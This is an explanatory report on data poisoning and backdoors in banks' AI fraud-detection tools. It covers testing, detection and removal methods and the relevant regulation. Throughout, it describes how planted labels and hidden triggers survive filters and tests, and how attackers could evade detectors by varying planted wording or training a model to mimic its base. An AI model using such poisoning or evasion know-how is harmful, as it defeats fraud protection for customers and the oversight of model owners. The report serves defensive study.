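Examples of a new scam are also unusual. The bank has few of them, they resemble each other more than anything else, and they may contain words that no other customer uses. An outlier filter can therefore remove the cases that the tool most needs to learn from. Discarding doubtful examples helped in the Cash App study, but there the company was checking customers' reports of what had happened rather than removing unusual examples.

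In a hypothetical example, a bank has 200,000 training examples, including 40 confirmed cases of a new scam. A fraudster has planted 100 messages of the same kind, which the bank has labeled "legitimate". The data team runs a filter and deletes everything it flags.

| Examples | Number | Share flagged | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legitimate messages | 197,900 | 1% | 1,979 | 195,921 |
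| Familiar frauds | 1,960 | 5% | 98 | 1,862 |
| New scam, labelled "fraud" | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| New scam, planted as "legitimate" | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |

The filter finds 80% of the planted messages, but a tool that flags anything with a fraud probability above 0.5 still misses the new scam. Before filtering, 40 of the 140 examples of the scam had the right label, so a model that could not tell the examples apart would give the scam a fraud probability of 0.29. After filtering, 16 of the remaining 36 have the right label, which raises the probability to 0.44.

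If the team had deleted only the planted messages that the filter found, 40 of the remaining 60 examples would have the right label. The probability would be 0.67, and the tool would catch the scam. Correcting the 80 labels instead of deleting the messages would raise the probability to 0.86. But someone would have to look at all 2,181 flagged examples, which would take about 360 hours at ten minutes each.

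A rule that takes less work is never to delete an example labelled "fraud" automatically. In this case, that alone would keep the 40 real scams and bring the probability to 0.67. However, an attacker who wants a rival's payments blocked would plant false "fraud" labels, and the filter could no longer remove them. To catch these, the team can review the 122 flagged examples labelled "fraud", which would take about 20 hours. It can set aside the flagged "legitimate" examples instead of destroying them, in case a victim reports one later.

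## Why can a poisoned model pass its tests, and which tests would catch it?

Filters miss some planted examples, so a bank also has to test the model after training. Ordinary tests can miss the damage because fraud is rare and because the test data may contain the same errors as the training data.

### How an overall score hides the damage

Suppose a tool scans a million messages, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and poisoning lowers its recall from 80% to 60%. For the table, we assume the tool raises 4,000 false alarms both before and after poisoning.

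| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 800 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.56% | 99.52% |

The tool misses twice as many frauds, but its accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points. Recall shows this damage clearly, but it can obscure damage limited to one type of fraud. If 20 of the 2,000 frauds are deposit scams, and the tool goes from catching 16 of them to none, overall recall falls only from 80% to 79.2%.

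In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues produced this kind of damage in a language model. They trained BERT to sort film reviews into positive and negative, used a model's internal representations to divide the reviews into 100 groups, and planted wrongly labelled reviews from one group at a time. With about two planted reviews for each real one in the group, accuracy fell by 50.6 percentage points on the worst-hit group and by less than one point on other reviews.

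A backdoor is even harder to find by chance. If one message in 100,000 contains the trigger, the chance that n random messages contain none is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 messages, a tester needs about 300,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, one extra missed fraud would probably go unnoticed, because a tool with 80% recall would already miss about 120 frauds among those messages. If the attacker saves the trigger until the tool is in use, it may not appear in ordinary test traffic at all.

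### When the test data have the same errors

Banks often take their test cases from the same export as their training cases, so planted or mistaken labels end up in both. In the earlier example, 20 deposit scams had the label "fraud" and 21 had the label "legitimate". If the test data contain the same mix, a good model that flags every deposit scam matches 20 of the 41 labels. A poisoned model that flags none matches 21, so it scores slightly higher.

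Frauds that nobody reports also distort recall. Suppose the tool catches 1,600 frauds, victims report another 400, and 1,000 more remain unknown. The bank calculates recall as 80%, but true recall is 53%. If poisoning then makes the tool miss 200 investment scams it would have caught, and those victims don't report them either, measured recall falls to 78% and true recall to 47%. Waiting for late reports helps only with frauds that victims eventually report.

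### Golden sets and running two models side by side

A golden set is a small, carefully checked set of cases, kept out of training, that every new model must get right. Bursztein recommends including both known attacks and normal content, so that a serious decline in performance shows up before the model reaches users. A bank's golden set would contain fully investigated cases with a known history, including several examples of each important type of fraud. If the people who label training data can't edit the golden set, one insider can't corrupt both the training labels and the golden set.

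A golden set tests for known problems. One that includes deposit scams would catch a model that had stopped flagging them, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of its cases. The set needs new cases as scams change, but the old ones should stay, because an attacker might otherwise bring back a scam that the bank no longer tests for.

Bursztein also suggests a "dark launch", in which the old and new models score the same live traffic but only the old model's decisions take effect. The most useful cases to review are those the old model flags and the new one clears. In the example of a million messages, the old model raised 5,600 alerts. Suppose the poisoned model drops 900 of them (400 frauds and 500 false alarms) and raises 500 new false alarms. Investigators who check a random 100 of the dropped alerts would find about 44 frauds.

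Some disagreement is normal, because even two models trained on the same clean data can differ on many cases. The important questions are how many of the dropped alerts are real frauds and whether those frauds share a phrase, a payee or a type of customer. The bank can also run the new model on traffic from a year ago, because more of those outcomes are now known.

Comparing the new model with the old one fails if both were trained on the same poisoned data, because they then make the same mistakes. The bank has a better reference if it keeps a model trained before the suspect data arrived. A trigger will also stay hidden if nobody uses it during the trial, as Kaspersky's test with a future timestamp showed.

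### Recall in small groups

The bank can calculate recall separately for each customer group, channel, type of scam and common phrase, but recall is unreliable for groups with few frauds. If the tool catches 80% of frauds in every group, it will still catch two or fewer out of five about 6% of the time. Among 200 groups with five frauds each, about 12 would look this bad by chance. Before concluding that something is wrong, the bank could combine several months of data for a suspicious group or test the tool on more confirmed frauds of that kind.

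An attacker may not target the groups that a bank already records. Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks usually did more damage to groups formed by clustering the model's representations than to groups defined by recorded traits. In a test on photographs of faces, the worst-hit cluster lost 55.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 40 points for the worst-hit group defined by age and race. A bank can use the same clustering method to look for groups of similar messages on which the model has unusually low recall.

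### Changing names and wording

Testers can insert possible triggers into known scams instead of waiting for a trigger to appear in a random message. The bank could list names and phrases that occur in several training messages labeled legitimate but in no confirmed fraud, then insert each into 50 scams that the tool normally catches. Testing 5,000 phrases would take 250,000 runs, fewer than the 300,000 random messages needed to see a rare trigger once. A trigger would change most of the 50 verdicts, while an ordinary phrase might change a few.

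A tester may not need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference and that some alternative words also worked, though its models produced harmful answers rather than fraud verdicts. Swapping words won't find a trigger based on a topic or a writing style, so some tests should rewrite whole messages while keeping the facts of the scam.

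Automatic edits to unknown messages have been less successful. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tested BBCaL, an existing method that changes a message step by step and checks how consistent the model's label remains. BBCaL missed nearly every backdoored message, partly because many of its scores were tied at the cut-off.

Their own method asks the model for a label and a short summary that explains it, then checks whether the summary reflects the message. The score is

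D = 1 − max(share of the summary's main words found in the message, similarity to the closest clause)

A high D means the explanation has little to do with the text. The method uses 256 clean examples to set the cut-off for each label, which is meant to send about 5% of clean messages for review. Liu and Zou tested two models on five tasks, such as judging sentiment and detecting abuse, with four types of trigger. Before the check, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. Afterwards, the success rate was 2% or less in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, task and trigger, but it was still 50% in the worst one.

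The check was much weaker when the attacker also planted convincing explanations. In that test, on news topics, 69 to 92% of attacks still succeeded with a 10% review rate. More elaborate checks lowered this to 46 to 63%. A fraudster who can only send messages usually can't plant explanations, but an insider or supplier might be able to. The method also needs a model that can generate explanations for its outputs, and one trained only to output a label may do this badly.

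### Reviewing a random sample of cleared cases

To find frauds that nobody flagged or reported, a bank needs to check some of the cleared cases. A small random sample will not reliably show how common these frauds are. In the example of a million messages, about one in 2,500 cleared messages was fraudulent before the attack and one in 1,240 afterwards. A sample of 1,000 would contain no fraud 67% of the time before the attack and 45% afterwards. A sample of 25,000 would contain about 10 frauds before and 20 after, but would take roughly 4,200 hours to review at ten minutes per case.

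The bank can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling risky cases more heavily. It can then estimate the total number of missed frauds by adding up, for each group,

frauds found × cases in the group / cases reviewed

For example, suppose 10,000 of the cleared messages concern large payments to new payees. If investigators review 500 of these and find 10 frauds, they would estimate that the group contains 200. If they review another 500 from the remaining 984,400 and find none, that larger group could still contain almost 6,000 missed frauds, at the usual 95% upper confidence limit.

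Reviewers should sample some of the messages with the lowest fraud scores as well as those just below the alert threshold, because a working backdoor can push a scam's score close to zero. They also need the whole case file and sometimes have to phone the customer.

### Examining the model itself

Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. They matter most for downloaded models, because the bank usually can't inspect their training data.

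Generating random text from a model is a weak test for backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 random texts from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor.

Localize-and-Detect, the auditing method that Sun and colleagues designed for models with a poisoned task, is more systematic. It has two stages:

1. It gives both models the same 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks and measures how much their probabilities for the next word differ. The three tasks with the largest differences go to the second stage.
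2. It collects 90 answers per task from each model. If some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's, the method reports poisoning.

The second stage is necessary because harmless training also changes a model's probabilities. Comparing with the base model is just as important, because without it the second stage wrongly flagged 28 of 30 clean models, whereas the full method flagged one.

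Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models. It detected poisoning and identified the right task in 56 of the 108 models based on Llama and 61 of the 108 based on Qwen. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. It identified the right task in 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers.

The method depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. An attacker can also avoid detection by wording the planted content in several ways, so that no single phrase appears often enough.

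For a bank, the bigger limitation is that all 141 tasks involved open-ended writing. Localize-and-Detect could help with a tool that drafts case summaries, but Sun and colleagues did not test it on models that choose between fixed labels. A model that labels cases as fraud or not fraud has only two possible answers, and both are supposed to appear often.

Testers can also find a backdoor by examining a model's weights. Khilar ranked word pieces by how strongly a fine-tuned model had learned to react to them, compared with clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors counted in the main test, the top-ranked word piece belonged to the trigger. The models were small, with well under a billion parameters, and the method failed when the attacker trained the model specifically to hide that signal.

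*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several such methods on backdoored versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The best method translates changes in the weights into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show how often they would detect an unknown backdoor. In a fraud tool, the word might be "legitimate", which would not look suspicious.

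They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model, so a high rank shows only that the model learned to recognise the phrase. A tester still has to add the phrase to a scam message and see whether the model's verdict changes.

No detection method in the comparison withstood every attempt to hide a backdoor. Methods that compare outputs or internal activity failed when the model was trained to behave like the base model on ordinary text, and methods that compare weights failed when parts of the network were rearranged. Someone who only sends messages to a bank can't do either, so these evasions are mainly a concern with suppliers.

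### Trying to remove a backdoor

Some methods try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Chen, Sun and colleagues, in *Lethe*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describe one that needs the original base model and a small set of clean examples, usually 10% of the training data. It trains a clean model on those examples using LoRA, then blends that model's weights with the suspect model's. The simplest form of blending is

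new weights = t × clean weights + (1 − t) × suspect weights

where t sets the clean model's share. Lethe normally uses a variation that follows a curve between the two sets of weights. It also adds dictionary definitions of a message's main words to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five language models and eight attacks. The table gives attack success rates for a Llama-2 model that labels the emotion in short messages.

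| Attack | No defence | Further training on clean data | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| BadEdit | 100% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| ROME | 99.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| LWP | 76.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

Lethe's clearest advantage was against CBA, a backdoor that activates only when several trigger words appear together. Further training on clean data did about as well against the other four backdoors, although it took several times as long. Lethe was less effective against a version of CBA designed to resist the blending. That version still succeeded 8.6% of the time according to the paper's text, but 15.3% according to its table.

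These results are weak evidence about the attacks a bank's customers could carry out. Of the five attacks on classifiers, only CBA works mainly through poisoned training data, and the others manipulate the model's weights. Chen and colleagues did not test clean-label poisoning, triggers based on sentence structure, or wrong labels that hide one type of fraud without a trigger. They also tested only English text.

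A bank may also struggle to provide the clean examples. If its supposedly clean data include investment scams labelled "legitimate", the new model will learn the same mistake, and blending the two models won't correct it. Chen and colleagues replaced the clean data with 1,600 examples written by another language model. CBA's success rate was still only 6.7%, but accuracy on ordinary messages fell from 91.3% to 86.2%.

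Removing a backdoor is easier when the bank knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method for finding the backdoor as a direction in the model's internal representations and editing the weights to remove it. Across six attacks, attack success rates were lower after this method than after the alternatives. The paper recommends targeted edits over broad retraining when information about the trigger is available.

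### Recovering from an attack

A bank that suspects poisoning should first stop all retraining, so the current model's mistakes do not become new training examples. It also needs a way to delay or halt automatic decisions while staff investigate, as Bursztein advises. Saving the suspect model and its training data preserves the evidence.

The next step is to return to an earlier model, which requires knowing when the poison arrived. Suppose the bank retrains in January, April, July and October. In November, investigators discover that a group of linked accounts began sending planted messages in March. The April, July and October models could all have learned from those messages, so the bank goes back to the January model. That model will miss newer scams, so the bank may need temporary rules or more manual reviews to catch them.

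Meanwhile, staff trace the planted examples. They can start with one known example and search for others that share an account, device, payee or unusual phrase, or whose labels the same person changed. This search has to be thorough because, as *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains, even a model retrained from scratch learns the trigger again if unidentified poison remains in the data. If the bank finds 225 of 250 planted messages, 25 remain, which was enough to create a backdoor in one of the small experiments described earlier.

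After correcting or removing the bad examples, the bank should retrain from the original base model. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data may not remove the backdoor, because backdoors only sometimes fade when the new examples lack the trigger. CBA remained fully effective in Chen and colleagues' test. If the bank doesn't know the trigger, it also can't directly check whether the backdoor is gone.

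Experiments with other kinds of further training have also had mixed results. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, added a second, known backdoor to models that already had one. This erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. They then trained the models to ignore the second trigger, which removed nearly all of the remaining original backdoors, but they still found traces of the original trigger inside a model they examined.

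Another option is unlearning, which is meant to reverse the effect of particular examples without retraining the whole model. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on image classifiers whose owners had already identified the poison, and found that how well it worked varied considerably with the type of attack. If a bank has the original model and its own training data, retraining is slower but more dependable.

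The golden set should now include scams from the attack, with and without the suspected trigger, and the new model should pass it. The bank can then run the new model on messages that the poisoned models cleared. If those models cleared seven million messages and the new one flags 900 per million, staff have 6,300 cases to review, which would take about 1,050 hours at ten minutes per case. They should begin with payments the bank might still recover and customers who may still be sending money. Before the next round of training, they also need to correct the labels of any frauds they find.

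## What do financial regulators and industry frameworks ask for?

Few rules for banks mention data poisoning by name. Most require or encourage banks to use accurate data, test their models, secure their systems and keep records, all of which help against poisoning. Some of these are law, while others are guidance or voluntary frameworks.

Crisanto, Currat and colleagues (2026), in *In data we trust?*, compared the rules in China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors. They found that most authorities deal with poisoning through existing rules on security and risk, and treat data quality separately. This split could leave a planted message undetected, because security teams look for intrusions, data teams look for mistakes, and a customer's polite message with a plausible label looks like neither.

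They also judge attacks during the training of generative models to be complex and less likely than attacks after deployment. That is reasonable for a model that a large supplier trains privately, but it fits a fraud tool less well because the bank keeps retraining the tool on messages from the public.

### The EU AI Act and its fraud exception

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. Article 10 requires these systems' training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

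Neither article is likely to apply to a typical fraud tool. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. A tool that searches chats and payment notes for scams would fall outside that entry even without the exception, because it does not assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The exception matters more for tools that check loan applications.

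Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI Act's exception for fraud detection covers only systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, and adding a human reviewer does not change which entry in the Act's high-risk list a system falls under.

| What the tool is for | Does the credit entry cover it, under the draft? |
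|---|---|
| Flagging scam messages and suspicious payments | No |
| Finding forged documents in loan applications | No, because of the fraud exception |
| Checking for money laundering only | No, although the fraud exception does not apply |
| Checking for money laundering and scoring credit in one linked system | It may |
| Scoring credit, with fraud detection as an extra feature | Yes |

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a fraud tool stays outside the high-risk entry even if a lender later uses its output in a credit decision. But the draft treats several components as one system if their combined purpose is a high-risk use, so a bank that builds fraud scores into its credit model would find it harder to argue that the fraud tool is outside the entry. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidelines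 are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Even high-risk systems have more time to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July, moved the Act's start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The exception spares banks paperwork on tools that protect customers, and it lets them respond to new scams faster. However, it also means the Act will not require banks to protect their fraud tools against poisoning, even though these tools learn from text that criminals write. From December 2027, the Act will require that protection for banks' credit-scoring models, although applicants write little of what those models learn from.

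### Laws that still apply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a fraud tool however the AI Act classifies it, because customers' messages are personal data. The GDPR requires a bank to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. A false "fraud" label on an honest customer would probably count as inaccurate, whether a rival planted it or an investigator entered it by mistake.

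Accuracy in this sense differs from a model's test accuracy, and the law does not require a model to be right every time. But Crisanto and colleagues report that the UK's data protection regulator has said that if inaccurate training data lead to inaccurate outputs that affect people, both the model's developer and the firm using it are likely to be in breach. Data protection laws may also give customers the right to challenge a fully automated decision and have a person review it, which could matter to a business whose payments a poisoned tool has blocked.

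EU banks must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the security of their computer systems and their dependence on technology suppliers. China requires banks to check that data from outside sources is authentic and legal, which is directly relevant to purchased training sets. The US has no general national privacy law, but the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs how financial firms use and protect customers' information.

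Many of these laws require firms to report data breaches, but a poisoning attack may not count as one. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. That could include an employee secretly changing the labels on customers' cases. But a fraudster who sends 250 messages through the bank's chat window has used the service as intended, so the bank might have no breach to report and the attack might never become public.

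### Which US model-risk guidance is in force?

Model-risk guidance describes how banks should build, test and monitor the models they rely on. The main US document was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that many articles still cite. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text. The paper by Crisanto and colleagues was published a month earlier, so its US section describes the old guidance.

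The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

Its sections on development, validation and monitoring cover data quality but do not mention poisoning. They describe assessing the data, having independent experts challenge the model, and comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. That comparison can't reveal frauds that nobody reports.

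The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or carry out tasks themselves, but includes other AI models. A language model that outputs only a fraud score would probably be covered, while one that drafts case summaries would not. Some tools are hard to place, such as the models that Lin and colleagues trained, which generated written reasoning to classify orders. The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their own risk management. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones.

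Examiners can also draw on OCC (2026), a framework for evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", which lists fraud detection among the uses. It covers data governance, testing, cybersecurity, suppliers and extensions to model-risk management. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a new guide too. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank should therefore still expect questions about a summarising tool that falls outside the model-risk guidance.

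### Voluntary frameworks

The U.S. Treasury's 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity warned about poisoning but set no requirements. It suggested a kind of nutrition label for suppliers' AI systems, showing what data trained the model and where the data came from. It also called for a shared vocabulary.

In February 2026 the Treasury released a shared vocabulary and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which more than 100 financial institutions helped develop. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Mushahwar and Rippe, 2026) describes the framework's main parts: a questionnaire that matches the controls to how far a firm has adopted AI, a spreadsheet of 230 control objectives, and a guidebook on putting them into practice. Another guide, more than 400 pages long, gives examples of evidence that a control works.

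The objectives for data include documenting training data and tracking its lineage, or provenance. The lawyers Mushahwar and Rippe expect examiners to want more than a written policy and to ask who owns each control, which system enforces it and what proves that it works. This is their prediction, not a legal requirement, but a fraud team could usefully practise for an examiner who picks one training example at random and asks for its full provenance record and a list of the tool versions trained on it.

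The FINOS (2026) framework is more technical. Version 3, dated 26 October, is an open catalogue of risks and controls for generative AI in finance, with links to the matching parts of the EU AI Act and other standards. One entry covers suppliers that change a model without telling their customers, which would leave a bank with test results for a model it no longer uses.

FINOS's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that when each firm turns broad principles into its own controls, firms waste money and the results are hard to compare. The paper is a reply to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Shared controls would help small banks in particular, but they could also lead banks to check that a control exists without testing whether it would catch a planted message.

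The table lists what a bank would need to show under each text. The texts include a 2020 report by the European Banking Authority and draft guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator, both of which Crisanto and colleagues discuss.

| Text | Status | Poisoning or data quality | What a bank should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Both | Suitable data, and measures against manipulation of it |
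| GDPR | Binding now | Data quality | A lawful reason for each use, a limit on storage, and a way to correct errors |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Not enforceable | Data quality | Testing and monitoring that match the model's importance |
| European Banking Authority report | Guidance | Both | That it follows new attacks and defences, and manages data quality throughout |
| Singapore's draft guidelines | Proposed guidance | Data quality | Regular checks for errors, anomalies and changes in the data |
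| Treasury's 2026 framework | Voluntary | Data quality, through lineage and documentation | An owner, a working system and evidence for each control |
| FINOS framework | Voluntary | Both | Which listed risks apply, and which controls address them |

None of these texts sets a maximum share of wrong labels or a minimum detection rate for planted examples. Any such number would be hard to defend because results differ so much across the published experiments.

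### Keeping messages long enough to trace poison

A bank can investigate poisoning only if it still has the messages and knows who sent them, but the GDPR and similar laws restrict what it can keep. A bank may use personal data only for specified purposes, must limit the data to what those purposes require, and must delete or anonymise it once it is no longer needed for them.

Suppose a bank deletes customers' messages after 12 months, and the victim of an investment scam reports it 18 months after paying. By then the bank has deleted the victim's messages from around the time of the payment, along with any the scammer sent from an account at the same bank. Investigators cannot search the training data for the same wording, although a model trained on those messages may still be in use.

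There are good arguments for keeping the messages longer. A bank has to correct inaccurate data, and it needs to be able to trace labels to correct them. The GDPR's preamble recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary. Deletion can also help a fraudster, who could plant messages, close the account and then ask the bank to erase the data, as any customer can. The bank can refuse if it still needs the data for a legitimate purpose, but it would have to suspect the account first.

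The case for deletion is also strong. Any message might turn out to be poisoned, so if that possibility were enough to justify keeping a message, a bank could keep every message forever. A customer who wrote to the bank about a missing payment may not expect the bank to study the message years later. Messages also mention relatives, illnesses and other people who never dealt with the bank, and a large archive of them is a target for thieves. To rely on a legitimate interest, a bank must weigh its needs against these concerns.

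Deleting old messages can limit poisoning. If a bank retrains from the original base model and uses only messages from the past 12 months, a planted message drops out of the training data after a year, even if nobody has found it. If the bank keeps five years of messages for training, the planted message can affect its models for five years.

Anonymising the messages doesn't resolve the conflict, because an investigator needs to know which examples came from the same account. A bank could instead replace customers' names with codes and keep different parts of the record for different periods.

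| What the bank keeps | What it can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Account codes and label history, without the text | Find examples from linked accounts, or labels that one employee changed | Search for a shared phrase |
| The same, plus a short code calculated from each text | Also find exact copies of a known planted message | Find reworded copies |
| The full text | Search for phrases, correct labels and test new models on old messages | |

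The codes are still personal data while the bank can link them to customers, so they also need a time limit. But they reveal much less than the messages, which makes a longer period easier to justify. The bank could base the time limit for full messages on its own records of how late victims report each kind of scam, and hold messages longer only when it has a specific suspicion. It should also exclude from the training set any old messages it needs for investigations. The bank would still miss some scams that victims report late, but it could explain its choice to both a privacy regulator and a bank examiner.

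Crisanto and colleagues note that once a language model has trained on a message, honouring the right to erasure may be very difficult, even if the bank deletes the message from its archive. Mushahwar and Rippe say that regulators may order a firm to destroy a model trained on improperly obtained data, which could leave a bank without its main fraud tool. They recommend building models in separate parts, so that a firm removing some data has to retrain only the parts that used it.

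This works well for one customer's request but less well for an attack. If a bank divides its messages at random among ten parts, 50 planted messages will almost certainly end up in nearly all of them. Keeping each customer's messages in one part helps, and keeping linked accounts together helps more, but the bank then has to store the links between customers and justify doing so under privacy law.

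Crisanto and colleagues point out that financial supervisors often have no authority over data protection, and recommend that supervisors work more closely with the regulators who do.
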